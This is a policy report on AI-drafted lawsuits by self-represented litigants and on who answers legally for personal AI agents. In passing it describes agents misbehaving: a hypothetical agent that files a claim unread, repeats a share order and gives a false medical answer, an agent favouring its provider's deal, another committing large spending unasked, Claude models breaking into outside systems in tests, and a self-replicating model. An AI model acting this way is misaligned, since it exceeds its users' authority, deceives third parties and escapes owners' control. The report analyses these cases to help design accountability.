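Judges disagree about how serious the surge in AI-assisted lawsuits is. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, reportedly regards the trend as a threat to the courts. A staff attorney at the Minnesota court told The New York Times that filings from people outside prison had risen 50% since around March 2025. Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, is less worried. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if the surge adds to their workload.

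Both views could be right, because a judge may spend less time on each complaint and still have too many of them. So far, the courts seem to have kept up. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases filed in fiscal 2023 to 2025 were about as likely to end within 180 days as those filed before the pandemic. But that measure can't include cases filed after mid-2025, when self-represented filings were still rising. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* reports that self-represented plaintiffs brought 22.3% of civil cases in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and it last passed a comprehensive expansion in 1990.

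### Whether AI-assisted plaintiffs do better

Cohen-Sasson studied what happened to 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. All were civil rights claims or claims in a mixed category called "other statutory". Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

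Judges dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring complaints whose cases had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cases with high-scoring complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. Among cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints won 6.4% (three of 47), and other plaintiffs won 8.4%. With only three wins in the first group, the difference in win rates is almost no evidence that high-scoring complaints do better or worse.

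The dismissals are surprising at first because the high-scoring complaints looked more professional, with 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others. Cohen-Sasson considers three explanations but can't separate them. First, a federal judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint mainly considers whether the facts in it make the claim plausible, and a chatbot can easily add statutes but can't supply what the plaintiff's supervisor said unless the plaintiff describes it. Second, easier drafting may bring in weaker claims. Third, a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may make a weak claim seem strong.

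The study also doesn't compare people who used AI with people who didn't. Someone who asked a chatbot about the law and then wrote the complaint in their own words would probably be in the low-scoring group. The result may therefore apply mostly to people who copied AI text with little editing.

Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. The share of self-represented cases that judges dismissed rose from about 60% to 63%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. Clear wins stayed below 1%. These figures are compatible with Cohen-Sasson's result, because a 7.5-point gap in about 14% of complaints would move the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

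Although the percentages were stable, many more plaintiffs got something, because settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Presumably some of these plaintiffs had good claims that they would not otherwise have brought, and some defendants paid to be rid of bad claims, but the data don't separate the two.

### State courts and Australia

State courts handle nearly all American cases, and the first systematic measurement of AI use there appeared in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* summarises research on complaints in four state courts. The researchers started with filings in which judges had identified invented citations, because AI had almost certainly helped to write them. They then estimated what share of new complaints resembled those filings more than complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, in Silicon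 Valley, that share rose from close to zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

Signs of AI use have increased most sharply among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with such signs rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of lawyers' complaints, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes that the overall figure excludes debt collection cases.

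These percentages are uncertain. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers describe their method as conservative. Even an exact figure would measure only how people write, because the share could reach 100% without any additional lawsuits if everyone who already planned to sue began using a chatbot.

State case counts are no more conclusive. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes. The National Center for State Courts doesn't know whether AI contributed. It probably contributed little in 2023, when Pangram flagged only 1% of the federal complaints in Shah and Levy's sample.

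Australia's Federal Court has had a similar increase. In fiscal 2025–26 it assigned judges 861 cases brought by self-represented people, up from 477 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court estimates such cases can generate two to three times as many hearings, orders and communications as cases in which everyone has a lawyer. The cause of the increase is not known. The court does not attribute it to AI, and mentions financial pressure and the difficulty of getting legal help as reasons people go without lawyers.

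Even the court's count of its current cases with self-represented parties is uncertain. For December 2025, EconoTimes gives 552 such cases out of 2,850 (19%), while *Litigants in person and the Administration of Justice*, a Federal Court of Australia speech, gives 367 out of 2,524 (15%). According to the speech, the court needs more staff to count these cases properly and has particular trouble counting self-represented defendants. The court has also begun research into why people sue without lawyers, which will draw on a decade of data (Neilson, 2026, *Federal Court wants to know what drives unrepresented litigants*). It is sensible to do this research before restricting AI, because a court that doesn't know why people come without lawyers may restrict the wrong thing.

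### Three objections from Georgetown

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is the most forceful criticism of Shah and Levy. It raises objections about causation, detection and blame.

#### Causation

The critic argues that people may be suing alone because they are poorer. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and someone who can't pay a $2,000 credit card bill can't afford a lawyer. Self-represented filings also rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis. The federal government has also reduced enforcement, which left more people to bring their own cases. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation.

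Shah and Levy concede that they have no comparison group, because everyone gained access to AI models at about the same time, and they "do not claim to identify a causal effect". They argue, however, that the sudden break after years of stability is hard to explain without AI.

The alternative explanations also have problems. If debt were the main cause, the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen, because people who fall behind on payments get sued, but it fell. The share of self-represented plaintiffs' cases with fee waivers, which federal courts grant to people who can't afford the $405 filing fee, also fell from 42.3% to 35.9% in Cohen-Sasson's data. The retreat from enforcement could explain some of the jump in fiscal 2025, when more than half of the increase occurred, but the share of cases brought without lawyers had already risen by three points the year before. AI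 probably contributed, though nobody can say how much.

#### Detection

The critic also distrusts Pangram because Shah and Levy cite only one benchmark of its accuracy, and that benchmark didn't include legal writing. Other research has found that detectors are prone to flag the work of non-native English speakers as AI-written and to miss paraphrased AI text.

This objection is weaker against the 18% figure than it first appears, because the complaints from 2019 to 2022 tested Pangram on legal writing, and it wrongly flagged only one of 800. Any AI text that Pangram missed would make the true share higher than 18%. The critic is also wrong to describe the 1,600 complaints as coming only from self-represented litigants. But the warning about extending this method to state courts was sound, as the Stanford researchers' range of 10% to 98% later showed.

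#### Blame

The third objection is that describing self-represented cases as a "burden" blames people for using the only help they can afford. Represented filings rose by nearly 8% between 2020 and 2025, and companies use AI too, particularly for debt collection in state courts. A court that restricted only self-represented people's use of AI would leave those companies free to file in bulk, and many debt collectors win because the defendant never responds.

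This is the critic's best argument, and the comparison of docket entries above supports it, since represented cases added more entries in total. But the critic overstates one point, saying that self-represented litigants now lose less often and settle more often but omitting that judges also dismiss slightly more of their cases. Shah and Levy also suggest giving courts more capacity, not keeping anyone out. Their suggestions include letting judges use AI more freely, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

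That last idea has its own fairness problem, because cases without lawyers are concentrated in the simple categories. People who represent themselves would be more likely to get automated justice than people who can afford a lawyer, and they would be the least able to notice if the sorting went wrong.

### What a limit would cost litigants

Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal civil cases since 1789, but few could use it well. A plaintiff has to identify the right court, state enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and follow rules that vary from place to place. AI has made a first draft much easier to write, and a rule against using AI would mostly affect people who have no other way to write one.

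Shah and Levy describe a rise in self-represented cases in Vermont's federal court, from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Immigrants whose applications had been pending for years at US Citizenship and Immigration Services had begun to share instructions for asking a federal judge to order a decision. One widely read Reddit post described using Microsoft Copilot to write the request and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it. The cases strained a small court, which some applicants had chosen because it was fast. But each applicant had a real application and a specific complaint about the delay. A ban on AI drafting would have reduced the court's caseload because many of them would have kept waiting instead of suing.

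The people who gain are often newcomers. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the high-scoring complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70.2% of the others. A limit aimed at serial litigants would miss most AI-assisted filers, while a general limit would affect many people who may be bringing their first case. Poor plaintiffs also seem to have gained. The share with fee waivers fell, but self-represented filings rose so much that the number with waivers probably grew by about 30%.

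Access to a court has some value even for people who lose, as Cohen-Sasson argues, since they have put their complaint to a judge. But that value is easy to exaggerate, because a person who spends $405 and several months on a hopeless claim might have been better off with honest advice on the first day.

In Australia, Sadnan Khan relied heavily on AI to bring an unfair-dismissal claim against the supermarket chain ALDI, although he had not worked there for the required six months. The Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, warned him about his prospects. When he continued, it ordered him to pay A$1,230 towards the expenses that ALDI incurred after the warning. This seems a fair way to divide the cost, because Khan became liable only once he had good reason to know that his claim would fail. This approach works less well against someone with no money, and it requires a tribunal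 official to read the claim early enough to give the warning.

Even a mild duty to check citations is harder to meet without a subscription to a legal database. Litigants might ask another AI model to check, but that is unreliable. In tests reported in *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 84.4% of the errors that researchers had planted in excerpts from briefs, but its combined accuracy score implies that around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models may do better, but restricted access to legal sources held back even the best systems in the tests. A court that requires verification could make checking easier by offering a free way to look up cases. Australia's Federal Court has taken a step in this direction by listing free legal databases in a practice note for self-represented litigants, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Federal Court to review self-represented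 litigants*.

### What the volume means for each position

Staff rules can't limit how many cases outsiders file, but they determine whether a court can use AI to handle them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt collection cases that the Los Angeles Superior Court had decided for the creditor because the defendant hadn't responded. In 4% of them, the court should not have given judgment at all, and in another 10% the amount was too high. When people reviewed such cases with an AI assistant that cited its sources, they made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time. The largest gains came on legal requirements that involve searching many documents, but they suggest that AI could protect absent defendants as well as save time.

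A court that bans its staff from using AI gives up these benefits, and litigants bear part of the loss. Shah and Levy overstate federal guidance when they call it a prohibition on drafting opinions with AI, since the 2025 guidance consists of suggestions. But many chambers do restrict their staff. The case for binding staff first is therefore stronger if the rules permit well-checked uses, such as searching a file for missing documents, and strictly limit AI's use in decisions. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a trial with the same Los Angeles court that will test AI error checks alongside legal referrals and clearer notices. The trial should provide better evidence on whether such tools help people without lawyers.

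Rules for everyone who files papers can stop some bad citations from reaching a judge, but they do little to reduce the number of filings. A complaint can cite ten real cases and still leave out the facts that a claim needs. Judges would probably gain more from complaint forms with plain-language questions about those facts, and from early warnings like the one Khan received. Charging for filings would reduce their number, but it would also keep out poor people with good claims.

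Gatekeepers could reduce the number of filings more than any other measure. If every federal complaint had needed a lawyer's signature in fiscal 2025, most of the 39,167 cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs could not have been filed unless the plaintiffs found lawyers. That requirement is too severe while courts still resolve cases at their usual speed. The $150 review in Vermont suggests a cheaper, voluntary version, in which a lawyer checks an AI draft without taking on the whole case. It would help only if lawyers could offer such reviews without becoming liable for everything that happened afterwards.

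A rule for chatbot providers is the only one of the four that could improve a claim before anyone files it. Before its chatbot drafts an unfair-dismissal claim, a provider could make it ask how long the user had worked for the employer, and every later user would benefit. Some American judges and legislators have begun to ask whether chatbots that act as lawyers should owe similar duties, and who should pay for their bad advice. But heavy liability could lead providers to refuse all legal questions, and many of the people turned away would have nobody else to ask.

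## Who is responsible when an AI agent deals with an institution for someone

Most rules for people who deal with an institution assume that a person signs a paper, intends something by it or holds a licence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft can read it before sending it, but an AI agent can send the institution a filing, an order or a request that no person has read.

Suppose a woman who has moved from Brooklyn to Salt Lake City has an AI agent handle her paperwork. She rents the agent from a software company. It files a small claim in New York against her old landlord for an $1,800 deposit, types her name at the bottom, and cites an appeals decision that doesn't exist.

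On Wednesday the agent is supposed to buy 20 shares of a $50 stock. The broker's system is slow to reply, so the agent repeats the order nine times and she ends up with 200 shares, which cost $10,000. The price falls 8% before she notices, and she loses $720 on the 180 extra shares.

On Friday her agent asks one of Utah's AI renewal services for more of her blood-pressure drug. The service asks whether she has had a recent blood test. The agent finds an appointment for one in her calendar and answers yes, but she had missed it.

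### Why the law doesn't treat the software as her agent

If she had hired a human assistant, agency law would settle much of this. It covers a person who acts for a principal and under the principal's control, if both consent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, which requires that the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". Software can't give that consent, even though it can carry out instructions.

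Consent matters because an agent who accepts the job also accepts duties. Human agents owe their principal loyalty and care, and must stay within their authority, which includes whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who is allowed to spend up to $100 on a courier but spends $150. If that exceeds the assistant's authority, the assistant owes the extra $50. By the same reasoning, a human who bought 180 shares too many might owe the woman $720, but her software has no money or anything else to lose.

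Agency law also protects people who deal with an agent. If a human assistant signs a contract without revealing that they are acting for someone else, the seller can hold the assistant to it, because the seller could judge only the assistant's ability to pay. A seller who unknowingly deals with an AI agent can't hold the agent to the contract.

The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, as Powell notes in an article on AI and legal personhood. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals partly with Indian law, says courts would probably treat an AI agent similarly, as the instrument of its deployer, and hold the deployer to what the agent did. The deployer is the person or body that configured the agent and gave it credentials.

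*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) defends the comparison with human agents anyway. The comparison's main attraction is *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work, because a victim would not have to prove that the user had been careless. But an employer can train and supervise its staff and usually carries insurance, while the woman can do little more than write instructions and cancel her subscription.

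Desai and Riedl think agency law is more useful as a list of problems for engineers to solve. One of their solutions uses the interfaces through which software sends requests to other systems. For example, a broker's interface could reject the second identical order on Wednesday, which no threat of a penalty would have stopped the agent from sending.

### When a contract made by software binds its user

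American legislatures have avoided the question of consent in contracts by treating the software as a tool. The main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person's review. The official comments call such a program "a tool of that person".

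Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments count the acts of a person's software as the person's own. Section 14 provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also covers contracts between an electronic agent and a person. The drafters explain that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". If the woman's agent had ordered a blender from an online shop, she would probably have to pay for it.

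The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stocks run low. But they foresaw in 1999 that AI might one day let software act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The rules on mistakes are less clear. Section 10 lets an individual cancel a transaction after making an error with the other side's software, such as typing 1,000 for 100, if the software gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and have gained no benefit from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that this section could also let people cancel purchases by AI agents that gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. The official comments, however, limit this protection to human errors and leave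 most errors by the software itself to the general law of mistake.

That law helps mainly when the other side had reason to know something was wrong. Ten identical orders within a minute might give it reason to know, but an order for an overpriced blender probably wouldn't.

UETA is also a poor fit for the woman's week. It leaves investment securities to a separate part of commercial law, so her contract with the broker matters more for the shares. The small claim isn't a contract, and she filed it in the one state that hasn't adopted UETA. Section 14 also doesn't determine who is responsible for a false statement about a blood test. UNCITRAL, the UN trade law commission, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, but it too deals with contracts, and it takes effect only where a country enacts it.

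### Which rules apply to her three mistakes

The small claim is the least regulated of the three. New York's duty to verify binds her only if the judge has adopted the model rule, and Part 130, which penalises frivolous papers, excludes small claims. In a federal court Rule 11 would apply, though her typed name would certify an inquiry that nobody had made. The small claims judge can ignore the invented decision and may reject the claim, but the legal basis for a fine would be doubtful. The landlord may get no compensation for the evening spent looking for the case.

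Her share orders go through a broker. Where Rule 15c3-5 applies, the broker must screen for duplicate orders, and regulators can discipline it if its controls were unreasonable. Disciplining the broker wouldn't automatically return the $720. To recover it, she would have to bring her own claim against the broker, whose contract probably says she accepted the risk.

The renewal request involves two AI systems, and the rules cover only one of them. Under terms like those of the Utah pilot, the renewal company must check the patient's identity and ask the right questions, and it did both. But an identity check can't show who typed the answers. A doctor who reviewed the request would see the same false answer, and so would a pharmacist if the company passed it on.

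If the missing test would have revealed a problem and she becomes ill, she can sue the renewal company, which will reply that her own AI agent gave it wrong information. The medical board has no power over her or the agent's supplier, and medical device law probably doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant.

| | Small claim | Share orders | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Cites an invented decision | Buys 200 shares instead of 20 | Reports a blood test she missed |
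| Staff rule | New York's policy, for court staff only | The SEC's own AI rules, for its staff only | Any AI policy the state or board has, for officials only |
| Outsider rule | Model verification rule, if the judge adopted it | Bans on fraud and manipulation, which require more than a mistake | None specific to AI |
| Gatekeeper rule | None, because she has no lawyer | The broker's duties to supervise and, in some cases, screen orders | Duties of the pharmacist and the named doctor, whom the state may have agreed not to discipline |
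| Tool rule | None on her agent | None on her agent | The state's agreement with the renewal service, but none on her agent |
| Who can be sanctioned | The woman, mainly by losing the claim | The broker, if its controls were poor | The renewal company, if it broke its agreement |
| What is left uncovered | The landlord's wasted time | Her loss, unless she can recover it from the broker | A false answer that nobody knowingly gave |

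An institution cannot sanction the company that supplied her agent, although the company's product made all three mistakes. The court, the broker and the renewal service also have no reason to tell each other about the mistakes, so none of them would learn that the same agent had failed three times in a week.

### Why fraud rules don't fill the gaps

A person who knowingly did what the agent did on Monday or Friday might have committed fraud. Fraud rules punish deceit, so they generally require proof of what the accused person knew or intended. Otherwise, someone who repeated a false statement in good faith would face the same penalty as a liar. In securities law, the Supreme Court derived the requirement from the Exchange Act's ban on "manipulative or deceptive" devices, which it read to mean deliberate conduct.

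The woman did not intend to deceive, because she didn't know what the agent had said in her name. The agent produced the false statements, but the law doesn't recognise it as a person, so its knowledge can't count. Her position would change if she discovered the invented decision and let the claim go ahead.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay would avoid the problem by defining intent by its function in the law. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. This is a good answer to the objection that only a conscious being can satisfy an intent rule, but it is less helpful in deciding whose intent it should be. A corporation's knowledge usually comes from people who work for it, and nobody at the software company knew about the blood test. Attributing the agent's "intent" to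 the woman would punish her for deceit she knew nothing about.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Negligence is easier to prove than fraud, because the victim needs to show only a lack of reasonable care. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the best-known case about a company's own chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on the basis of negligence.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot had linked to the page that stated this policy.

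Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

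The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't supply the contract terms its defence relied on. But the decision's central point seems right, and it would apply to the renewal service if the service's software wrongly told the woman that she didn't need a blood test.

It applies less easily to the agent she rents. Air Canada put the chatbot on its website to deal with customers, and could have tested it against its own policy. The woman can't test her agent against every court rule and broker interface it might encounter. If the standard is reasonable care, she may have met it by choosing a reputable product and giving it sensible instructions.

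### Suits against developers over users' court filings

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, seeking to hold it liable for what a self-represented litigant had filed. The insurer alleges interference with a contract, unlicensed practice of law and abuse of process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

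The complaint concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that the settlement prevented her from reopening it. She allegedly uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with its help, then used it to bring a new lawsuit against Nippon.

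In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) set out both sides' arguments.

OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the knowledge or intent that two of the three claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them, and showed its intent in how it trained the model. Nippon also cites a report in which OpenAI described AI agents that had hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on their goal. That wording is embarrassing for OpenAI, but an agent can pursue a goal persistently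 without its developer wanting a particular settlement to fail.

The unlicensed-practice claim depends less on intent. Kalish argues that a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help without a licence would have broken the law, since Illinois exempts only people who represent themselves. But Nippon relied on the state's Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and restricts unlicensed persons. Kalish thinks a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services was the more obvious fit, but Nippon didn't use it.

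Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the important question in the case is whether OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to give legal information but stop before doing a lawyer's work. This focus on product design is more promising because a court could examine the design without deciding what the software intended. Nippon makes a similar point in its later brief, but product liability isn't one of the three claims in its complaint.

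OpenAI's strongest argument is that a user chose to file the papers. That argument would be weaker in the woman's case, because her agent filed the small claim without asking her. The landlord might have an easier case than Nippon on this point, but his losses are far too small to justify a federal lawsuit. New laws may not help him either. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, but the bill would give the right to sue to affected users, and the landlord is the user's opponent.

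### Who should answer for the agent

#### The user

The simplest answer is that whoever uses an agent is responsible for what it does. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves the end user with final responsibility for choosing to use the service, though it expects the agent to shield the user from harm. The best argument for this view is the reason agency law protects third parties. If a user could keep an agent's profitable trades and disown the others, nobody could safely deal with the agent. Institutions also know who the user is, but often don't know which software that person used.

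The main objection to holding the user responsible is that she may have had no way to foresee the agent's mistake. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises this problem for British negligence law, which holds people responsible for harm they could reasonably foresee. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. The objection should weaken over time, because a user who knows that agents often invent citations can hardly claim that she couldn't have foreseen another. Even then, she can't fix the software, and many self-represented litigants couldn't pay for the damage.

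#### The provider

The best argument for holding the provider responsible is that it can correct a fault for every user at once and spread the cost of the remaining mistakes across all its customers. The provider may also have its own interests. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with the seller, which a user who sees only the purchase would not discover.

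Some AI systems split a task among sub-agents that the user can't observe. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a provider that builds such a system shouldn't be able to blame the user for failing to step in, because the provider made that failure predictable.

But the provider doesn't know that the woman missed her appointment, and it can't stop a determined user from lying to its product. *Operational Agency* accepts that a user's malicious prompt can relieve the provider of responsibility, though a provider that made misuse easy might still share the blame. Some agents also have no commercial provider, because people can run open models on their own computers.

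Choosing between the user and the provider makes no difference when they are the same organisation. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during the company's own security tests. Anthropic was both provider and user, and the affected organisations had no relationship with the agent.

#### Whoever had control

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing responsibility according to who controlled the harmful step. A court would read the agent's log and ask four questions about that step.

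1. Did a person set the overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the person had granted?
4. Was it high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or had legal consequences, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

If the agent pursued the user's goal by means the user neither chose nor approved, much of the responsibility moves to the developer or deployer that failed to restrict the agent. If the agent abandoned the user's goal for another, Yao would free the user of all responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

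Yao's main example comes from a report in *The New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the outreach, but a request for meetings shouldn't count as permission to spend that much money. Yao would therefore look at whether the product had a spending cap or asked for approval before making the commitment.

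All three mistakes served goals the woman had set. She wanted her deposit, some shares and her tablets. But each step had legal, financial or medical consequences, and the agent didn't ask her first. Under Yao's approach, the software company would probably bear most of the loss, unless she had knowingly switched off the agent's confirmation requests. Even switching them off wouldn't have given the agent permission for everything.

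The best argument for this approach is that it rewards precautions that would have worked. One question on Friday ("Did you have the blood test on the 12th?") would have prevented the false answer. Some coding agents already ask before they run commands or change files. Yao wants similar checks before an agent commits money, publishes claims about people or does anything else with legal consequences. California's AB 316 is a small step in this direction. According to Yao, it prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence, but it doesn't specify how to divide the loss.

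One practical drawback is that the software company may hold the log and has an interest in keeping a poor one. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective. Frequent confirmation requests could also become useless, because people who approve thirty a day stop reading them.

Cost is the most serious problem. Nobody will pay an expert to reconstruct an agent's decisions in a dispute over an $1,800 deposit, and a small claims judge has perhaps half an hour for the whole case.

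Yao's approach is also about who pays for harm, whereas a court or broker has to decide at once what to do with a filing or order. It would make sense to separate the two questions. The institution could treat the agent's act as the woman's own, so that the judge could reject the claim without asking how the software worked. She could then seek her losses from the software company, according to who had control. That would be fair only if the institution's penalty stayed mild when she had taken reasonable care, and if the company's terms couldn't take away her claim against it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on the user, but she is unlikely to challenge such terms in court over a $720 loss.

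## How institutions could identify, admit or refuse private parties' AI agents

The small claims court can hold the woman to her agent's filing only if it knows the filing is hers. The filing has a typed name on it, but an agent could type someone else's name. An institution that wants to hold people responsible for what their agents do needs a way to connect each agent to a person, and a policy for agents it can't connect to anyone.

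As of late 2026, no court, securities regulator or medical board seems to have adopted rules for AI agents that act for members of the public. The connections that brokers offer to customers' agents come closest, but these are commercial products, and each broker sets its own terms. The other evidence is proposals, a few laws written for other systems, and a lawsuit in which a retailer tried to block an agent.

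### Credentials that name the principal

An agent credential works like a power of attorney that a computer can check. The user proves her identity to an issuer, such as a bank or a government identity service. The issuer gives her agent a digitally signed record stating whom the agent acts for, what it may do, up to what value and until when. The institution checks the signature to make sure nobody has altered the record, and checks that the user hasn't cancelled it.

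Alan Chan and colleagues worked out much of the underlying idea. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), they compare an agent's identifier to an aircraft's, which identifies one plane and also helps an investigator find others of the same model. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds "identity binding", a link between an agent and someone the law can hold responsible. In the woman's case, the court could learn from the binding who she is. With an identifier for the product, the court, the broker and the renewal service could discover that the same software had failed all three.

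*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample exchange in which an agent's credential lets it negotiate and buy data licences worth up to A$50,000 until the end of 2026. The agent proposes a purchase for A$12,000. The other side's system confirms that the agent is registered, that its authority is still in force and that the purchase is within the limit. It also applies the contract between the two parties, which lets the agent buy but not negotiate. It then allows the purchase and records the decision.

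The protection depends on how the user words the limit. If the woman had capped each share order at $1,000, all ten of her agent's orders would have passed, because each was for $1,000. A cap of $1,000 on the day's total would have stopped the second order. No wording would have caught the invented court decision or the false answer about the blood test, because a credential shows who sent a statement but not whether it is true.

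The main drawback for users is a loss of privacy. If the woman's agent carried the same number everywhere, her broker and the renewal service could match their records about her. Issuers could avoid this by giving her a different number for each institution while leaving the product's identifier the same. She also shouldn't need a credential to ask about a filing deadline, which anyone can do anonymously today.

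Requiring a credential could also shut out people who rely on help. A man with dementia whose daughter runs an agent for him may be unable to pass an identity check. The credential would have to name both of them and record her authority to act for him, but many families never put that authority in writing.

Organisations already use software that identifies the agents on their own systems. But Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards show only that someone gave an agent access, not who is legally responsible for the agent. The British AI researchers Nicholas Jennings, Michael Wooldridge and Gopal Ramchurn raised the same problem in an open letter to the UK's AI minister in October 2026. They asked for common standards that would let an agent "prove whom it acts for and show the limits of its authority".

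### A registry checked before every interaction

Blycha and colleagues go furthest, proposing that governments deal only with registered agents and check the registration before each interaction. They compare this to the registration of companies and vehicles, which ensures that somebody is answerable for harm afterwards, though it doesn't prevent all harm.

Under one proposed scheme, the owner registers an agent when creating it and attaches machine-readable instructions on what it may do. When the agent tries to do something important, a separate program checks the action against those instructions and the institution's terms. The program can allow the action, refuse it or send it to a named person for a decision. An agent without a valid registration cannot proceed.

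The public part of the register would be "name-blind". Anyone could look up an agent, but only the registrar would know its owner, and local law would determine when the registrar had to reveal the name. This reasonably addresses the fear of a public list of who uses AI for what, but the registrar could still leak the names, or a government could use them to find its critics.

Registration would be most useful against agents that nobody admits to owning. The proposal cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The experiment made it trivial to break into each machine. A copy that spread this way would have no owner to register it, so any institution that checked the register could turn it away.

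But the check works only on software that presents itself as an agent. If the woman's agent logs in to the court's website with her password, the court sees an ordinary user and has no reason to consult a register. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on the proportion of agents registered, and argue that each institution that refuses unregistered agents puts pressure on other institutions' users to register. That pressure may work between businesses, which want to keep their trading partners, but it is less likely to influence someone who files one small claim in ten years.

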